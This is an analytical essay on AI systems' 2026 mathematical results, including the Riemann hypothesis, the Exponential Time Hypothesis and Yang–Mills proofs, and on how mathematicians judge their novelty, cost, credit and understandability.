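Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) write in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 major open problems and reported results on 372 of them, or roughly 9 per cent. OpenAI counted 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. By that count, the model fully solved about 6 per cent of the problems it attempted. That is an extraordinary rate for major open problems, but a mathematician who gives the model one such problem should still expect it to fail.

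The model used about three hours of computing per result, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost about the same, each of the 372 results cost about $1,100 to $11,000 with failures included.

Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42 per cent of the results. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. Mistakes matter more when results depend on one another. For example, the paper on whether an algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions relies on two other results from the same release, and no one had confirmed either by 10 October.

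Only ten of the results came with their prompts, so outsiders can't check how much guidance the model had on the rest.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about prime numbers in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which begins as an infinite sum:

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers *s* for which the sum does not converge. Its *zeros*, the values of *s* at which it equals zero, determine how regularly the primes are spaced. Apart from well-understood zeros at the negative even numbers, every zero has a real part between 0 and 1. The hypothesis is that this real part is always 1/2.

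One of OpenAI's October papers proved that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8, the first result of its kind. If no zero has a real part above some number θ, the standard formula for the number of primes below *x* is wrong by at most roughly $x^\theta$. About 279 trillion primes lie below 10¹⁶. Ignoring smaller factors, θ = 7/8 allows an error of about 100 trillion in the formula's estimate of that count, while the Riemann hypothesis (θ = 1/2) allows about 100 million.

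In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had proved that at least 67.2 per cent of the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function have a real part of 1/2. The previous bound was 41.6 per cent. An employee who isn't a mathematician had asked the model to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all of these zeros do, and left the mathematical choices to it. Scientific American reports that the model tried 650 ideas that failed, used 60 other copies of Claude to check its approaches, and received little from people except encouragement. The mathematician James Maynard saw no way for such methods to prove the full hypothesis.

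On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Because this proof was a collaboration with an expert, the August result is better evidence of what a model can do with almost no guidance.

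The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it against four criteria, which KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) traces to a blog post that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published nine days before:

- *The statement is right.* It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it, so Alpöge couldn't have adjusted it to suit the proof.
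- *The code compiles.* Dozens of people compiled it and got the same file.
- *The code proves that statement.* Two independent programs compared what Alpöge had proved with the statement in Mathlib.
- *The proof is valid.* Several checkers accepted it, including two that themselves come with a proof that they can't accept a false one.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the individual checks. One independent checker went through the whole proof in under half an hour.

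The proof is much harder for people to read. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that it fills more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge released it without a written paper. Reading it at a page a minute, eight hours a day, would take almost a year and a half. On 22 November, KIberblick wrote that nobody had yet understood it. Three days later, a 76,000-line version appeared, less than half a per cent of the original length. Michael Rubinstein's computer checks, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), also confirmed it.

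Number theorists would have known of an earlier proof, so nobody had to search the literature to check whether the result was new. But mathematicians have to understand the proof's ideas to judge how new they are.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions, each involving three yes-or-no variables, can all be met at once. With $n$ variables, there are $2^n$ possible sets of answers. Some algorithms avoid trying every set, but under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, even the best of them needs at least about $2^{\delta n}$ steps on the hardest lists, for some fixed $\delta$ greater than 0. An algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than $n$, such as one that takes $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ steps, would refute the hypothesis.

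OpenAI and Anthropic each produced a 2^o(n) time algorithm for 3-SAT in October 2026. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic states that a Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. This is the strongest claim of autonomy among the three cases, although people had posed the question decades earlier. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) points out that a generic prompt can also hide the expertise used to choose the problem, train the model and check the solution.

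OpenAI's version came with a Lean proof. According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), researchers posted simpler proofs within days, which would have been hard to do without understanding the main ideas. Two companies also reached the result separately, which makes it less likely to have been a fluke.

The result is important partly because computer scientists had shown that many other problems are hard to solve if the hypothesis is true. Those arguments no longer give a reason to think the problems are hard. The better-known question of whether P equals NP remains open.

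### Yang–Mills theory and credit

Yang–Mills theory is the mathematical basis for physicists' description of the strong nuclear force. One of the Millennium Prize problems asks mathematicians to rigorously define a quantum version of the theory in four dimensions and prove that it has a "mass gap", a minimum energy above that of empty space. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated, computer-checked proof that such a quantum version exists. The mass gap was still an open problem in late November.

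A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. Human judgement matters more here than for the Riemann hypothesis, because the task is to construct something with certain properties, and experts have to decide whether the properties stated in Lean are the right ones.

The committee of Douglas, Gross and colleagues also found, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests. Readers who don't know which parts of the approach came from earlier papers will give the AI system too much credit for choosing it. Relying on earlier work doesn't make the proof less valid, but it does make it weaker evidence that the system can find its own approach.

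### Solved problems that people had already solved

It can be hard to tell whether an answer to a less famous problem is new. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. He deleted the post after Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called it a misrepresentation. GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom hadn't known about, and "open" on the site meant only that Bloom knew of no solution.

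The website lists 1,179 conjectures, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, which is a lot for anyone to keep track of, so I don't think its maintenance was unusually careless. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of the conjectures changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, and that some of these had been solved years earlier. GPT-5's searches were also useful because they found solutions that had been forgotten.

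Solving an obscure problem is poor evidence of discovery unless someone has carefully searched the literature for an earlier solution. A problem that few people have worked on may be easier to solve, but fewer people will recognise a solution that already exists.

A solution can also be partly new. Tao describes a range from answers copied out of the literature to answers that combine known techniques in new ways, which is how a lot of good mathematics works. In an example from Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. The trick replaces one kind of space with an object from another area of mathematics. Sauer and a co-author had used it in a paper, a third mathematician later extended their work in another, and both papers appear in the solutions. Sauer called the solutions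 deeply creative.

Mishra and colleagues concluded that models struggle to apply ideas from one field to another. The models they tested were much weaker than today's best systems and wrote only a few sentences per solution, so that limit may no longer apply to the best systems.

### Counting the most-discussed problems

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, looked at mathematics as a whole. The analysis ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and counts how many people or AI systems have resolved. Of the top 100, 32 fell in the six months to early December 2026, during the wave of AI results. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four.

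This count avoids the bias that Tao describes, because problems that AI systems failed to solve stay on the list. It is also much less likely to include problems with forgotten solutions, since mathematicians would probably notice if one of their most-discussed problems already had an answer. It doesn't show how many attempts the successes took or what they cost.

In August, *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* looked at several well-known lists of open problems and found only three that people had solved with AI in 2026. It called this weak evidence that discovery had accelerated.

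Most of the AI results are general proofs, so searching for counterexamples can't explain them. A counterexample is a single case that disproves a conjecture, such as one number that breaks a claim about all whole numbers, and a computer can search through a great many cases. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The share in OpenAI's October release was similar, at 78 of 372.

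### Solutions and understanding

In September 2026, before the results on the Riemann hypothesis and Yang–Mills theory, 25 Fields Medalists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but argue that solving them is only a proxy for understanding, which is mathematicians' real goal. They say that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks.

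The objection resembles the one about rubrics. A problem becomes famous partly because mathematicians expect solving it to require new ideas they can use elsewhere. A company that aims only for the solution may get one that nobody can learn from. The first version of the Riemann proof, which had 250,000 pages and no explanation, was nearly such a solution.

Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, answers a harsher critic, the Association for Human Mathematics, which had condemned OpenAI's October release on the grounds that mathematicians did not ask for the work. Aaronson says this is as if G. H. Hardy had received Ramanujan's remarkable, unsolicited formulas and asked who wanted them. But Aaronson also wants human understanding to stay at the centre of mathematics, and expects that people who understood the ideas in the 372 results could do many new things with them.

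The two sides therefore agree on the goal but disagree about whether a large number of solutions helps people reach it. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis supports Aaronson's view, because people understood and simplified it within days. The shorter version of the Riemann proof is also encouraging, although 76,000 lines of Lean are still not an explanation. The medallists' worry applies more to the other results. Experts will study the proof of a famous hypothesis because they want to know how it works, but the same readers will have to choose among hundreds of less famous proofs.

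### From mathematics to other research

People posed nearly all the questions that these systems answered. The August work on the zeta function is a partial exception, because Claude was working on the Riemann hypothesis and ended up with a result on a related question. Chandra and colleagues thought that agents were bad at switching to an easier problem that is still interesting. But the related question was already well known, and mathematicians had been improving the 41.6 per cent bound and earlier bounds for decades, so Claude did not have to work out whether anyone would care about the answer. When Chen and Jiang asked a model for new problems, they found the results "not so exciting", though their models were weaker.

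Mathematics also has a decisive check, so a system can try hundreds of ideas and discard the bad ones. As of August, the evidence was mixed on whether other fields with quick checks were advancing at a similar speed. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* found a sharp rise in reported software vulnerabilities, where an attack often either works or doesn't. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed 9 vulnerabilities in 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. But the same review found no clear acceleration in several long-running efforts to improve algorithms, such as making a chess program stronger or training a small language model faster, although progress on each can also be measured by a single number. Companies may have spent less on these problems or kept their best results secret. If neither is true, a quick check isn't enough on its own to accelerate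 progress.

Experimental science usually lacks such a check. Huang Xiaoyi's Chinese-language report on PaperBenchX (2026) describes a partial check, in which agents repeat published experiments in specialist simulation software. Experts in 12 fields prepared 93 tasks and confirmed that each was feasible. A task counts as fully reproduced if the agent earns more than 90 per cent of the marks. GPT-6 Astra fully reproduced 14 per cent of the tasks, more than any other agent. Seventy of the 93 tasks were not fully reproduced by any agent.

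These low figures partly reflect the high threshold, since GPT-6 Astra earned 59 per cent of the marks on average. Across all the agents, scores averaged above 60 per cent for building the models and running the simulations, but only about 43 per cent for whether the results supported the scientific conclusion.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to simulate eight small antennas inside a phone. It wrote a key dimension into its settings file but left it out of the structure that the software simulated. The simulation ran smoothly and some results even matched the paper, so nothing alerted the agent to the mistake, whereas a Lean proof with a missing step does not compile.
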